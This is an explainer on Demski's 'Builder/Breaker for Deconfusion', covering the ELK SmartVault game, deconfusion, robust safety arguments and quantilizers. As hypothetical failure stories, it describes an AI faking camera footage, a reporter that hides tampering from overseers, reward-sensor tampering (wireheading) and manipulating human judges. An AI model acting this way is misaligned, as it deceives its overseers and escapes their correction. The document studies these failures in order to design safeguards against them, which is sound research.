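# Abram Demski's "Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion": a method for conceptual alignment research

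## The builder-breaker game in the ELK report, and what deconfusion means

*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* is a short post by the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, published on 29 September 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers discuss their work. AI alignment is the study of how to get AI systems to do what people intend. Demski argues that a game other researchers had used to test proposals can also show researchers which of their concepts are confused. One player, Builder, proposes a plan for safe AI and argues that it works. The other, Breaker, looks for cases in which the plan fails. Demski observes that after enough play, the same words keep turning up, such as "optimization", "agent" and "values", and that confusion about them seems to be what keeps the players from making progress. He calls the post a "grab-bag of thoughts" and wrote it for people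 who already knew the game and used the word "deconfusion".

The builder-breaker game comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021. "Deconfusion" is a term from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older nonprofit.

### From failure stories to a game

Christiano described the procedure in *My research methodology* (2021), before it was framed as a game between a builder and a breaker. He wrote that his research basically alternates between thinking up an algorithm that might produce an aligned AI and thinking up a plausible story in which that algorithm fails. The failure he had in mind was "egregious misalignment", in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction.

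One of Christiano's examples starts from an AI that predicts what its cameras will show after given actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for plans whose videos get high ratings. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do and finds a plan that quietly takes control of the cameras and makes them show a fictional scene that looks better than any real future would. Christiano did not know whether or when this would happen, but he saw no contradiction between the story and anything he knew about the world. That was enough for him to drop the algorithm and look for another.

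If he can't find a failure story that rules out a whole family of algorithms, he fills in the details of an algorithm, because a concrete proposal is easier to attack than a vague one. If every algorithm seems bound to fail and he has no new ideas, he fills in the details of the failure stories to check whether they are coherent.

In December 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu turned the procedure into a game between two players, a builder and a breaker. Their report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, is about how to train a model to report what it knows, including facts that its human overseers cannot see. This problem is now usually called ELK. They illustrate it with the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. An AI operates the machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what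 the camera will show afterwards. People judge the predicted footage, and the AI carries out a sequence whose footage they like.

Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. But the predictor could hardly have forecast that footage correctly without some internal trace of the tampering. The ELK report therefore adds a second output to the model, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. If the reporter is honest, people can reject a bad plan without understanding how it works. Training an honest reporter is difficult because nobody can supply correct answers for the cases that matter most.

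### One round, and the rounds after it

A round of the game has five steps. The first one in the ELK report goes like this:

1. Builder proposes a training strategy. Here it is to train the reporter only on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and to hope that it stays honest in harder ones.
2. Breaker proposes a test case in which the strategy might fail. Here the predictor and the human both reason by means of Bayes nets, and the two nets are different.
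3. Builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in that case.
4. Breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
5. Builder can argue that Breaker's scenario is implausible, for instance by asking for more detail and finding an inconsistency in it.

If Builder wins the argument, Breaker has to find another test case. If Breaker wins, Builder needs a new strategy.

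A Bayes net is a diagram of variables in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. If you know the values of some variables, you can use the net to calculate the probabilities of the others' values. In the test case, the human's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net might have no such variable, and might instead have one for every point in space, recording what is there.

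Builder hopes for a reporter called the direct translator, which finds the diamond's location in the predictor's variables and sets the human's location variable to match. Breaker answers with the human simulator, a reporter that works out what a person would conclude from the actions and footage alone and gives that as its answer.

The two give identical answers on the training questions, because people could tell what was going on in all those situations. So they have identical loss (the measure of error that training reduces), and nothing in the data favors the honest one. If the people who label the data make a mistake, the human simulator scores better, since it copies the mistake. Their answers differ only when the SmartVault does something that people can't detect, and in those cases the human simulator reports that all is well.

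Christiano and colleagues say only that it is not obvious whether training would produce the direct translator or the human simulator. Breaker has not shown that it would produce the human simulator, but under the report's rules the possibility is enough, and Builder has to try again.

Builder's next idea is to have a person operate the SmartVault, try to fool other people, and label the results truthfully. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator builds a plan around flaw 9, while an observer happens to check flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the answer wrong in training, as Builder intended. Breaker replies with a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter does as well as the direct translator on every training example, but it still misses an attack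 that exploits physics no human knows about.

So Builder brings in AI assistants to teach people new science. Breaker replies that training these assistants might take too much computation. A solution to ELK has to be competitive, meaning it can use only a little more computation than training the unsafe system would, and training a network to predict the world could well take less computation than training assistants that can explain the same knowledge to people. Builder then proposes "imitative generalization", a speculative method that searches directly for the change to the human's Bayes net that would let people predict best. Breaker points out that the best net might contain no variable for "diamond" or "robber", in which case the people using it could no longer answer the original question.

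Christiano and colleagues call this last obstacle ontology identification. An ontology is the set of things and categories that a mind or a model uses to describe the world. They treat ontology identification as a crucial part of ELK, and much of ARC's research at the time went into it. They identified the obstacle after the builder lost four rounds in a row, each for a narrower reason than the last, and they probably couldn't have stated it so precisely at the outset.

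Breaker can count something as a failure only if the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong. Borderline cases, where people might argue about whether the diamond is "really" still in the room, don't count. Neither player has to be fully precise, but both must be able to be more precise if asked, much as mathematicians can leave a proof informal if they could fill in the gaps.

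Failure stories sometimes turn out to be inconsistent under this kind of scrutiny. Christiano had earlier given a failure story for imitative generalization in which the AI models the world atom by atom. He found it inconsistent because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. He then replaced the atomic model with one that was only lower-level than the human model, or alien to it, and the original difficulty returned.

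### Why ARC works in the worst case

These rules heavily favor Breaker. Worst-case reasoning means rejecting a proposal as soon as Breaker finds one possible case where it fails, however unlikely. Christiano and colleagues require only that the case be logically consistent and physically possible, so Breaker can suppose that an AI reasons with one tidy Bayes net, even though nobody expects a real AI to do so.

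Their main reason is a fear that an alignment method that works on AI of roughly human ability might fail soon after AI passes that level, with little warning and too little time to develop another. A method that depends on people catching the AI's tricks is the obvious candidate for this kind of failure. They therefore want methods that work however far developers scale up their models and whatever those models learn.

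Christiano's other reasons are about convenience. He argues that the harder problem may be easier to work on. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail usually takes less effort than finding out how it behaves in practice, so a researcher can get through many ideas quickly. Researchers can also use toy cases, which are easy to reason about. Finally, an algorithm that survives a very wide range of imagined failures has a good chance of working on future systems that nobody can yet describe.

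Christiano argued that a method which fails on simple reasoning in toy cases is unlikely to succeed on complex reasoning in real ones, since he had seen no proposal that needed the complexity in order to work. That is a reasonable ground for rejecting proposals but a weaker one for trusting those that remain, and he expected a lot of experimental work to follow any success on paper. The Alignment Research Center says on its home page that the approach may also completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models.

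ARC hoped to find either an algorithm that appears to solve ELK on paper and is ready for testing, or a test case that defeats every algorithm anyone can think of and undermines the intuition that ELK ought to be solvable. Such a test case would at least show where the difficulty lies. In his earlier essay, Christiano had put the chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He said this estimate came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions", and he listed feasibility among his biggest concerns about the method.

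The ELK authors expected significant progress toward one outcome or the other by the end of 2022. As of June 2026, according to Michael Winer of ARC in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), the center was working mainly on ways to estimate a neural network's behavior from its internal structure, without relying on samples of its output. It regards this as the most promising approach to the ELK report's broader agenda.

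### What deconfusion means

ARC's game begins once someone has a proposal to attack. MIRI's researchers had been working on a different difficulty, which was that people in the field might not yet understand their own terms well enough to state the problem. In MIRI's research update (2018), Nate Soares called the remedy "deconfusion", by which he meant, roughly, making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

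His first example is infinity. He recalls that at ten he was as confused about it as the best mathematicians of 1700 had been. If 8 plus infinity is still infinity, for example, then subtracting infinity from both sides seems to give 8 = 0. By twenty he was no longer confused. He was not a better mathematician than they were, but he had learned concepts that later mathematicians, above all Georg Cantor, had worked out.

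Cantor made this improvement by giving "the same size" an exact meaning: two collections have the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. Suppose we add eight new objects to the counting numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. We can pair the new objects with the numbers 1 to 8, the old 1 with 9, the old 2 with 10, and so on. Nothing is left over, so adding eight objects has not changed the size, which answers the first question. The second question no longer arises. Adding eight objects and adding none give the same size, so "infinity minus infinity" has no single value, and the step that led to 8 = 0 was invalid.

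A ten-year-old can learn this in an afternoon. Soares stresses that point because it means one person's deconfusion can pass to others who could not have managed it themselves. Demski notes in *Deconfusion*, the Alignment Forum's short entry on the word, that the term is not specific to AI. He last updated the entry in March 2021, a year and a half before his post on the game.

Soares suspected that the central words of AI alignment, including "optimization" and "aiming", were as confused as "infinity" was around 1700. Part of his evidence was that if someone pressed him to explain either word, he would have to be careful not to talk nonsense. He also granted that outsiders would have to judge this kind of progress mostly by abstract argument, with few demonstrations to support it. That is a real weakness. Infinity is an easy example to use because everyone can now see that the confusion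 was resolved, but nobody had similarly clarified "optimization".

Some alignment problems seem to arise only when a system is "reasoning about the real world", a phrase that Soares tries to define. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, reasons only about a board, which is one reason nobody fears that it will take over the world. Soares first considers that the phrase might mean that the possibilities the system considers must literally include reality as it is. He rejects this because ancient people reasoned perfectly well without any idea that physical equations describe the universe. He then considers that the system might have to build small representations of reality, but this doesn't explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as one when a chessboard does not. He leaves that question open. Both times he proposes a definition and then produces a case that breaks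 it, which is more or less what the builder and breaker do in the ELK report, published three years later.

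## Demski's rules for the game, and how they differ from Christiano's

In ARC's game, Builder proposes a training strategy, which survives as long as Breaker can't describe a case in which it fails. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski also requires Builder to argue that the plan is safe.

### Robust plans

Demski lists five properties that Builder's argument should have, at a minimum:

1. It states its assumptions clearly.
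2. Each assumption is as plausible as possible, because any doubt about it is a way for the plan to fail.
3. There are as few assumptions as possible, because each one adds a way to fail.
4. Every step of the reasoning is sound.
5. The conclusion is a meaningful guarantee of safety.

Demski calls a plan "robust" if it has such an argument. He thinks the game is a good way to understand what Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, calls "security mindset". This is roughly the habit of demanding a positive reason to think a system is secure, even after you have blocked every attack you can think of.

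The more assumptions an argument needs, the less likely it is that all of them are true. With ten independent assumptions, each 95% likely to be true, the chance is only about 60%. Merging several assumptions into one sentence doesn't help, because the merged assumption is less plausible than any of its parts.

Demski says little in defense of this standard. He grants that some endeavors don't need robust plans, but says that AI safety seems to him to need them. He also notes that anyone skeptical of the arguments for AI risk will naturally doubt the need for robust plans. In a later comment, he says his main reason is that failure could be so extreme that humanity gets only one attempt.

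In a footnote, Demski suggests counting the "safety margin", the number of assumptions that could turn out false without the case for safety collapsing. Suppose Builder has three arguments for safety, one using assumptions A and B, another using A and C, and a third using B and C. If any one assumption is false, one argument still stands, so the safety margin is 1. A single confident argument has a safety margin of 0, and Demski says he would love to have even that.

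Suppose, for illustration, that each assumption is true with probability 0.95, independently of the others. (The figure isn't Demski's.) Each argument needs two assumptions, so it works with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. At least one of the three arguments works whenever two or more assumptions are true. All three assumptions are true with probability 0.857, and exactly two are true with probability 0.135, for a total of about 0.99. Having three arguments instead of one therefore reduces the chance of having no working argument from nearly 10% to about 0.7%.

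That improvement depends on the three assumptions being independent. If they all rest on the same belief about how neural networks learn, they may all be false together, and then the spare arguments don't help.

The safety margin also doesn't depend on how likely the assumptions are to be true. If each assumption were true with probability 0.6, the margin would still be 1, but the chance that at least one argument holds would be only 0.65. A single argument from two good assumptions would be more likely to hold, even though its margin is 0. Demski warns that people could inflate the margin by lowering their standards, so a paper might report a margin of 6 even though none of its arguments is conclusive.

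### Breaker's two jobs

Breaker has two jobs. The first is to show that an assumption is implausible by describing a plausible case in which it is false. The second is to find a hole in the argument, which is a case that seems to fit all the stated assumptions but still ends badly.

Restating the opening round of the ELK report in these terms shows the difference. Suppose Builder assumes that people answer every training question correctly, and concludes that a reporter that matches their answers will be honest everywhere. The human simulator shows that this conclusion doesn't follow. It matches every training answer, so the assumption holds, but it isn't honest about tampering that people can't detect.

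Builder could make the argument work by assuming that training favors reporters that translate the predictor's own variables. Breaker can then attack that assumption. For example, the predictor's variables might be so unlike human concepts that translating them takes more computation than imitating a person.

Demski points out that Breaker only needs to find a gap in the reasoning and needn't be able to work out everything that follows from the assumptions. Builder then has to either reason in more detail from the same assumptions or state an extra one, and an extra assumption makes the plan less robust.

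When Breaker challenges an assumption, Demski wants the players to consider similar counterexamples too. One counterexample may be very unlikely, but if Breaker could obviously give many others like it, their combined probability may be too high to dismiss. For example, fifty mutually exclusive counterexamples with a probability of 0.1% each have a combined probability of 5%.

### Why Demski calls the game cooperative

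Demski finds it more useful to think of the game as cooperative than as a contest, since Builder and Breaker both want a plan that avoids catastrophe. Each player is mainly responsible for avoiding one kind of error, false positives or false negatives. He doesn't say which player has which, but presumably Breaker guards against accepting an unsafe plan and Builder against rejecting a good one. One could also score the game as a contest, as in AI debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge.

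Thinking of the game this way changes what counts as a good objection. Suppose Builder wants to protect the diamond in the SmartVault with one camera. If Breaker says the camera can't see behind the pedestal, Builder will add a second camera. A more helpful objection would be that an AI might learn to fool any set of sensors people rely on. Demski wants Breaker to "strike at the heart of a proposal" in this way and rule out as many similar proposals as possible.

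It also gives the game an early and a late stage. Early on, plans and objections are informal. If Breaker thinks a plan is doomed whatever its details, this is the time to produce a counterexample that shows why. So if Breaker can find only a fiddly technical objection to Builder's proof sketch, that suggests the plan is plausible on its own terms and that Builder needs to make it more formal before anyone can judge it. Late in the game, plans and objections are both very formal.

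Breaker might have a vague feeling that the whole plan is hopeless but find only technical flaws. Demski thinks these flaws are still worth reporting, because they help Builder improve the plan if the feeling is wrong, and at least let Breaker rule out specific versions one by one if it is right.

ARC also starts with vague plans and adds detail later. But Christiano and colleagues say they very rarely need to be fully precise to tell who will win, so most of their play belongs to what Demski calls the early game.

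### Why a "what if" is not a prediction

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by giving it a numerical reward. An agent wireheads when it takes control of the reward signal instead of doing what its designers wanted to reward. Demski thinks someone who read a lot of alignment research could mistake Breaker's objections for predictions and conclude that researchers are confident such agents will wirehead. He says he could easily forgive this mistake.

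A cleaning robot might get its reward from a sensor that measures how clean the floor is. Throughout training, the reward rises when the floor gets cleaner, which fits the lessons "clean floors are good" and "high sensor readings are good" equally well. A robot that learned the second lesson might clean floors while that was the easiest way to raise the reading, then tamper with the sensor once it could. Breaker only has to point out that the reward signal doesn't rule out this robot, not claim that training will produce it. Builder then needs some other reason to think the plan is safe.

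Demski adds that a plan that relied on agents to wirehead would be roughly as doomed as one that relied on them not to, because Breaker would then ask "What if the agent doesn't wirehead?" This question and its opposite can't both be predictions, but each is a good objection to the plan it is aimed at.

Wireheading belongs to a class of counterexamples that Demski considers very important. Whenever people teach an AI through feedback, the feedback fits both what they mean to teach and a precise model of the feedback process. An AI that takes good feedback itself as its goal will plausibly try to manipulate whatever produces it. The human simulator in the ELK report is another example. Because these counterexamples come up so often, he thinks any robust plan has to confidently rule them out.

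He credits Tom Everitt and colleagues with significant progress on the problem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent gets feedback only on the situation it is in, so it can never experience anything that contradicts the hypothesis that value is whatever number the reward circuit puts out. If people could also give feedback on hypothetical situations, they could describe one in which the agent has tampered with its reward and give it a low value. But Breaker can object to this too, because the agent might try to manipulate the people who judge it in those other situations.

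### Counterexamples with probabilities

Demski says the game doesn't require worst-case reasoning. He expects some readers to object that such reasoning doesn't suit deconfusion, because researchers need to understand what is going on before they can engineer for the worst case. Builder can instead argue for a probabilistic conclusion, such as that a catastrophe is very unlikely. Breaker still looks for counterexamples, but Builder can answer one by stating an assumption that makes it improbable.

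He gave an example in a reply to Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who had complained that the game steers people away from promising ideas. Builder says that at least one of a set of coin flips will come up heads, and Breaker replies that they could all come up tails. Demski says the right response is to work out the probability. Ten fair coins have a 1 in 1,024 chance of all coming up tails, which might be too high if the result would be a catastrophe. With a billion coins, the probability has about 301 million zeros after the decimal point, so Builder can ignore it. Breaker would still win a worst-case game, because a billion tails in a row is logically consistent and physically possible.

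This calculation assumes that the coins are fair and independent, so a good Breaker would attack that assumption instead. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone has replaced them all with two-tailed coins, the plan has at least that chance of failing, however many coins Builder adds.

### Comparing the standards

In *My research methodology*, Christiano looks for an algorithm for which nobody can tell a plausible failure story. Demski instead requires Builder to give a positive argument for safety. A lack of failure stories is weaker evidence than a good argument, because Breaker may have failed to imagine a failure that could happen.

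One commenter on Christiano's essay described the two standards as different levels of caution. The stricter one requires researchers to write out an argument from concrete premises, each highly likely to be true. Christiano replied that this seemed to him to be the same method with a later stopping point. After trying for a while to find a failure story, he said, you can start asking why there doesn't seem to be one, and try to write an argument that there can't be. At best, he expected some convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a plausible failure, rather than a literal proof of safety. So the main difference is that Demski wants Builder to present the argument with the proposal, while Christiano would start on it only after Breaker could no longer find a failure story.

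They also differ about unlikely cases. ARC's rules let Builder argue that Breaker's scenario is implausible, but Builder has to do this by finding an inconsistency in it or showing that training would produce the honest reporter after all, rather than by arguing that it is improbable. Christiano and colleagues write that the strategy must not fail in the Bayes-net case, "regardless of how likely that is".

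Christiano's earlier essay is less strict as written, since it asks for a "plausible" failure story. But when the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked how compelling a story had to be, Christiano said that he treated a story as plausible until proven implausible, and called this "a pretty low bar". He also allowed himself to adopt an explicit assumption about the world and discard every story that violates it. His example is the strategy-stealing assumption, which says roughly that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence, people have a similar strategy that works about as well. Demski's Builder can also adopt assumptions, but has to ask how probable they are.

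Some readers of the ELK report also wanted probabilities. Akash, a participant in ARC's ELK contest, wrote in a review under ARC's announcement of the report that it seemed strange to drop a proposal because of a single counterexample. He found it more natural to rank proposals by how likely they were to reduce the chance of misalignment. He asked, for example, whether ARC ever thought a proposal raised the chance of getting an honest reporter by about 2%.

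Another commenter asked ARC how likely various regularizers were to help. These are extra penalties during training, such as penalties on complicated or slow reporters. The report describes possible worlds in which each penalty would help and others in which it wouldn't. An ARC researcher replied that the method wasn't well suited to answering most such questions. Once he gave up on the worst case, he would turn to "much messier and more empirically grounded reasoning" and put most of his effort into designing experiments. He still expected ARC's theoretical work to help in practice by suggesting algorithms and difficulties to consider in that messier process.

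This reply is a problem for Demski's probabilistic version. The coin example is easy to judge because everyone knows how often a fair coin lands tails, but nobody knows how often training would produce a human simulator. The game can make Builder state the assumption that it won't, and Breaker can show that the assumption is open to doubt, but neither learns whether the risk is 1% or 50%. Demski does allow Builder to test an assumption, but then the probability comes from the experiment, and the game contributes only the choice of what to test.

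### Comparing the aims

Demski recommends playing the game on the whole alignment problem, at least for a while, before settling on one part of it. He names some established sub-problems, including reward hacking and impact measures (ways to measure an AI's side effects so as to limit them), and says that no specific plan fits them all together. Someone who solves one sub-problem from first principles may find the solution doesn't fit into any overall plan. He contrasts this approach with the ELK report, in which ARC used the game on a single sub-problem.

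That is true of the ELK report but not of Christiano's earlier work. In *My research methodology*, Christiano starts from a complete scheme for training and using an AI. As each scheme fails, he moves on, from human feedback to AI assistants that help people judge outcomes, and then to imitative generalization. The last two failure stories both involve an AI that knows things people can't get out of it, which is the problem the ELK report isolates. So Christiano had done roughly what Demski recommends, by playing the game on something close to the whole problem before choosing a part. But his version of the whole problem was narrower, since it covered only deception and resistance to correction. Demski lets players start from "avoiding AI X-risk" (the risk of an existential catastrophe), or from whatever statement of the problem seems right to them.

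Finally, Christiano plays the game to get an algorithm he can implement and test, while Demski plays it to find out which concepts need work. Demski describes a "Paul-ish" approach of repeatedly attempting partial solutions and a "MIRI-ish" approach of first trying to state the problem clearly. He cautions against applying these labels to the actual Paul Christiano or MIRI, and says the Paul-ish approach is also meant to reach clarity, through iteration.

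Christiano had made a similar point when he asked whether any other field had succeeded with a method like his. His best example was cryptography. In its early days, he wrote, you could describe the method as telling a story about how someone learns something about your secret. These stories only gradually turned into formal definitions, such as semantic security.

For example, suppose we call an encryption scheme secure if an eavesdropper can't unscramble the message. Suppose also that anyone can encrypt with the scheme, that it always encrypts the same message in the same way, and that the eavesdropper knows the message is either "attack" or "retreat". The eavesdropper can encrypt both words and see which result matches the intercepted text. This reveals the message without unscrambling anything, so the definition is too weak. Semantic security rules this out by requiring, roughly, that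 seeing the encrypted text gives an eavesdropper no practical help in working out anything about the message except its length.

So a search for failures can produce better concepts even when the researchers mainly want a working system. Christiano hoped for something similar in alignment, and felt there was "some precise problem here that we are groping towards". He also admitted the comparison was imperfect. Most theoretical computer scientists get past the informal stage quickly and spend most of their time on precise definitions. They can specify a troublesome graph completely, but nobody can specify a story about the world in that much detail.

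In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, asked why the analogy hadn't made Christiano much more pessimistic about alignment, as it had made him. Christiano replied that he wasn't sure, and that he might become more pessimistic if he worked through cases where people's analyses had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways. In his experience, though, theorists could usually describe attacks that a system's security proof didn't cover, and the main problem was that people didn't make security a priority. He guessed that he could quickly describe such attacks himself for almost any practical system claimed to be provably secure.

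## From failed plans to clearer concepts

*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* includes an exercise for finding out which concepts need work. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Play the game on the whole alignment problem until you have a vague but plausible plan in plain English.
2. Ask which terms you have to define more rigorously before you can fill in the plan's details or judge it properly.
3. Try to operationalize those terms, which means replacing them with definitions precise enough to use in an argument or a test.
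4. See whether the new definitions rely on other concepts that confuse you, and if so, work on those.

The players attack plans, and they define a word only when a plan they can't yet reject depends on it.

### Attacking a plan instead of a definition

Demski says the game is to some extent the ordinary method of philosophy, especially analytic philosophy. But the best-known counterexamples in analytic philosophy attack a definition directly. Many philosophers had defined knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963, Edmund Gettier described a man, Smith, who has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Smith himself gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but hardly anyone would say he knew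 it.

Philosophers have been trying to repair the definition ever since, and others have kept finding cases that break the repairs. It's hard to see where this would end, because a repair has to agree with people's intuitions about every case anyone can invent.

A plan gives the players another way to judge a definition. Suppose Builder proposes that an AI running a chemical plant may open a valve only when it knows the tank is empty. Breaker describes a day when the gauge is stuck at "empty" and the tank happens to be empty. The AI's belief is true and justified, like Smith's, and opening the valve does no harm that day. But the gauge will still read "empty" when the tank is full. So Builder has to replace "knows" with something like "has checked by a method that almost never gives the wrong answer". The plan doesn't depend on whether that is what "knowledge" really means. But a definition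 made for one plan may be useless if the players later drop that plan.

Demski thinks it's fine, and important, for researchers to study a concept because they are curious about it, and he doesn't ask anyone to give up a pet project on consciousness. But he thinks people who want to choose their research by explicit reasoning should first refine a high-level plan and then work on the vague terms in it.

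He gives two examples of such plans, one from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger and one from Rohin Shah. In *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* (2021) he had called Hubinger's approach "objective-focused" and Shah's "generalization-focused". Roughly, Hubinger's plan is to find a training objective that rewards good behavior, then make sure that the trained model adopts that objective as its own goal. Shah's plan also needs a good training objective, but the next step is to make sure that good behavior in training carries over to unfamiliar situations. Hubinger's plan requires an account of what it means for a neural network to have a goal. Shah's may not, but it does require an account of what counts as behaving well in untested situations.

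Demski says both plans are extremely vague and rely on conditions that nobody knows how to achieve. He uses them only to show how the sub-problems would have to fit together. A commenter on *refactoring alignment attempt 2*, another of his attempts to break the problem down, objected that such breakdowns usually don't "cut reality at clean joints". The commenter wanted each sub-problem to involve only a few components of the system, ideally just one. The objection matters here because a plan that divides the problem in the wrong places could lead researchers to define the wrong terms.

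### A worked case: "optimize, but not too hard"

Demski calls quantilizers a "venerable illustration of the right way of doing things". Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed them in 2015, long before Demski's post. Demski doesn't lay out their development as a game, so the game below is a reconstruction, though most of its moves come from published work.

Builder first proposes writing down a goal and having an AI find the action that scores highest on it. Breaker replies that the written goal will leave something out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an AI that is told to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Builder can add "don't cause a crash" to the goal, but Breaker will find another omission.

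Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains why patching the goal doesn't work. A score may track what people want very well for ordinary actions but not at all for extreme ones, and a powerful search ends up selecting extreme ones. This is a form of Goodhart's law, roughly the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it.

Builder therefore proposes that the AI should optimize, but not too hard. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes the idea as having the system "not try so hard" and use plans that are clever enough without being maximally clever. Nobody can judge this plausible-sounding proposal without knowing what "too hard" means.

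Builder might try giving the AI a limited goal, such as making exactly 1,000 paperclips. Breaker answers that the AI could still use every resource it can get to make sure that it has made 1,000 and that its sensors aren't faulty. Next, Builder might let the AI settle for any plan that is good enough, say one with a 99.9% chance of producing at least 1,234,567 paperclips. But the first plan the AI considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, which would also be good enough.

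Both definitions limit how much the AI has to achieve but not how strange its methods may be. This suggests defining "too hard" by how far the AI departs from actions people already have reason to trust.

To do this, a quantilizer starts from a trusted range of actions, such as those a person might take, each with the probability that the person would take it. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the best fraction q, so q = 0.01 means the top 1%.

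Write D(a) for the probability of action a in the trusted range, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The quantilizer throws away everything below the cutoff, then multiplies the remaining probabilities by 1/q so that they add up to 1 again. So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that this also holds for an action that straddles the cutoff. Now let h(a) be the harm that action a does, which is zero or more. Multiply both sides by h(a) and add up over all the actions:

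Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)h(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of the trusted range, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times as large. If an action from the trusted range has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one in 10,000 chance.

To see why, imagine a million equally likely actions, one of which is catastrophic. The top 1% contains 10,000 actions. At worst, the catastrophic one is among them, and the quantilizer picks it one time in 10,000. An AI that always took the highest-scoring action would pick the catastrophic action every time if it scored highest.

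Builder can now define optimizing "too hard". If the trusted range has expected harm c and people will accept expected harm of up to r, then any q below c/r is too hard. The argument doesn't define "catastrophe", which Demski counts as a strength because it needs fewer assumptions that way.

A result by Taylor, reported by MIRI, also supports this definition. If all you know about the harm is that it's low on average in the trusted range, no strategy with the same guarantee about harm has a higher expected score than quantilizing.

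### Breaker attacks the trusted range

*Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted ranges would come from. Taylor and colleagues call this the main problem with quantilizers, because the range has to be safe to sample from but also contain enough good actions for the top 1% to solve the task. If only one in a billion of the plans a person might come up with would cure a disease, Builder would need a q of about one in a billion. Multiplying the base risk of one in a million by a billion gives a bound of 1,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

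Builder also has to know the base risk, and nobody can confirm a risk of one in a million without observing millions of actions. In practice, Builder would probably train a model to imitate people. If the model occasionally produces actions no person would take, some of them may score very well, and the quantilizer will favor those. If the model predicts a person's choice almost perfectly, the quantilizer has little more than one action to choose from.

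The argument also fails if the score leaves out benefits as well as harms. If half the trusted actions have a large hidden benefit and the other half have an equally large hidden harm, the average is zero. But the top-scoring actions might all come from the harmful half, and their harm would then exceed 1/q times that average. Carey shows that quantilizing has no guarantee unless there is a limit on how large the hidden benefits can be.

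Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a simulated hopping robot was scored on leaning forward, when the real aim was to keep moving without falling over. In all three tasks, the agents that simply maximized the score did badly at the real aim, and the quantilizers beat them. But the hopping task was the only one where a quantilizer (with q = 0.01) did much better than plain imitation of the human demonstrations. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task where the guarantee applied. So the guarantee was a poor guide to where the method would help, though the quantilizers were only approximate.

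Breaker next attacks the assumption that the AI makes a single choice. Suppose a disaster requires five unusual steps in a row, and a person has a one in 100 chance of taking each. The person would take all five about once in ten billion tries. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses each step separately might take all five every time, because the bad action could fill the top 1% at every step. Each choice can make the bad action up to 100 times as likely, so five choices can make the disaster up to ten billion times as likely.

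Builder could have the AI quantilize over whole plans instead, which brings the factor back down to 100. But when plans have thousands of steps, the best 1% may be only slightly better than a typical one, so the AI loses much of its usefulness. MIRI says Taylor had already shown that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Finally, Breaker can ask what happens if a quantilizer builds another AI. *Embedded Agency* says the quantilizer has no special reason to make the new AI a quantilizer too. MIRI suggests it might avoid building a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre by the standards of the trusted range. That's a weak defense if the range comes from human behavior, since people build powerful optimizers all the time.

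Builder's definition still works mathematically, but the plan now depends on what makes a range trustworthy, what counts as one action, and how an AI's successors inherit its limits. The last step of Demski's exercise is meant to find further concepts like these, which are much easier to work on than "too hard" was.

### Why Demski asks for less than "true names"

In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth sets a higher standard for definitions. He says researchers should look for the "true names" of concepts, meaning mathematical formulations that keep working as intended no matter how hard someone optimizes against them.

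His example is a secure electronic device that leaks a radio signal. The designers make sure that the leak has zero correlation with the signals inside. An adversary can still learn something, because correlation measures only linear relationships. For instance, if the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the leak is its square, the correlation is zero, but anyone who receives the leak can tell whether the signal was 0. If the designers instead make sure that the leak has zero mutual information with the internal signals, no adversary can learn anything about them from it.

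Wentworth uses the example to argue against people who think every measure must eventually fail. He also thinks that searching for one true name soon leads to others, and he lists optimization, goals, world models, abstraction and counterfactuals, much the same chain of terms that Demski expects.

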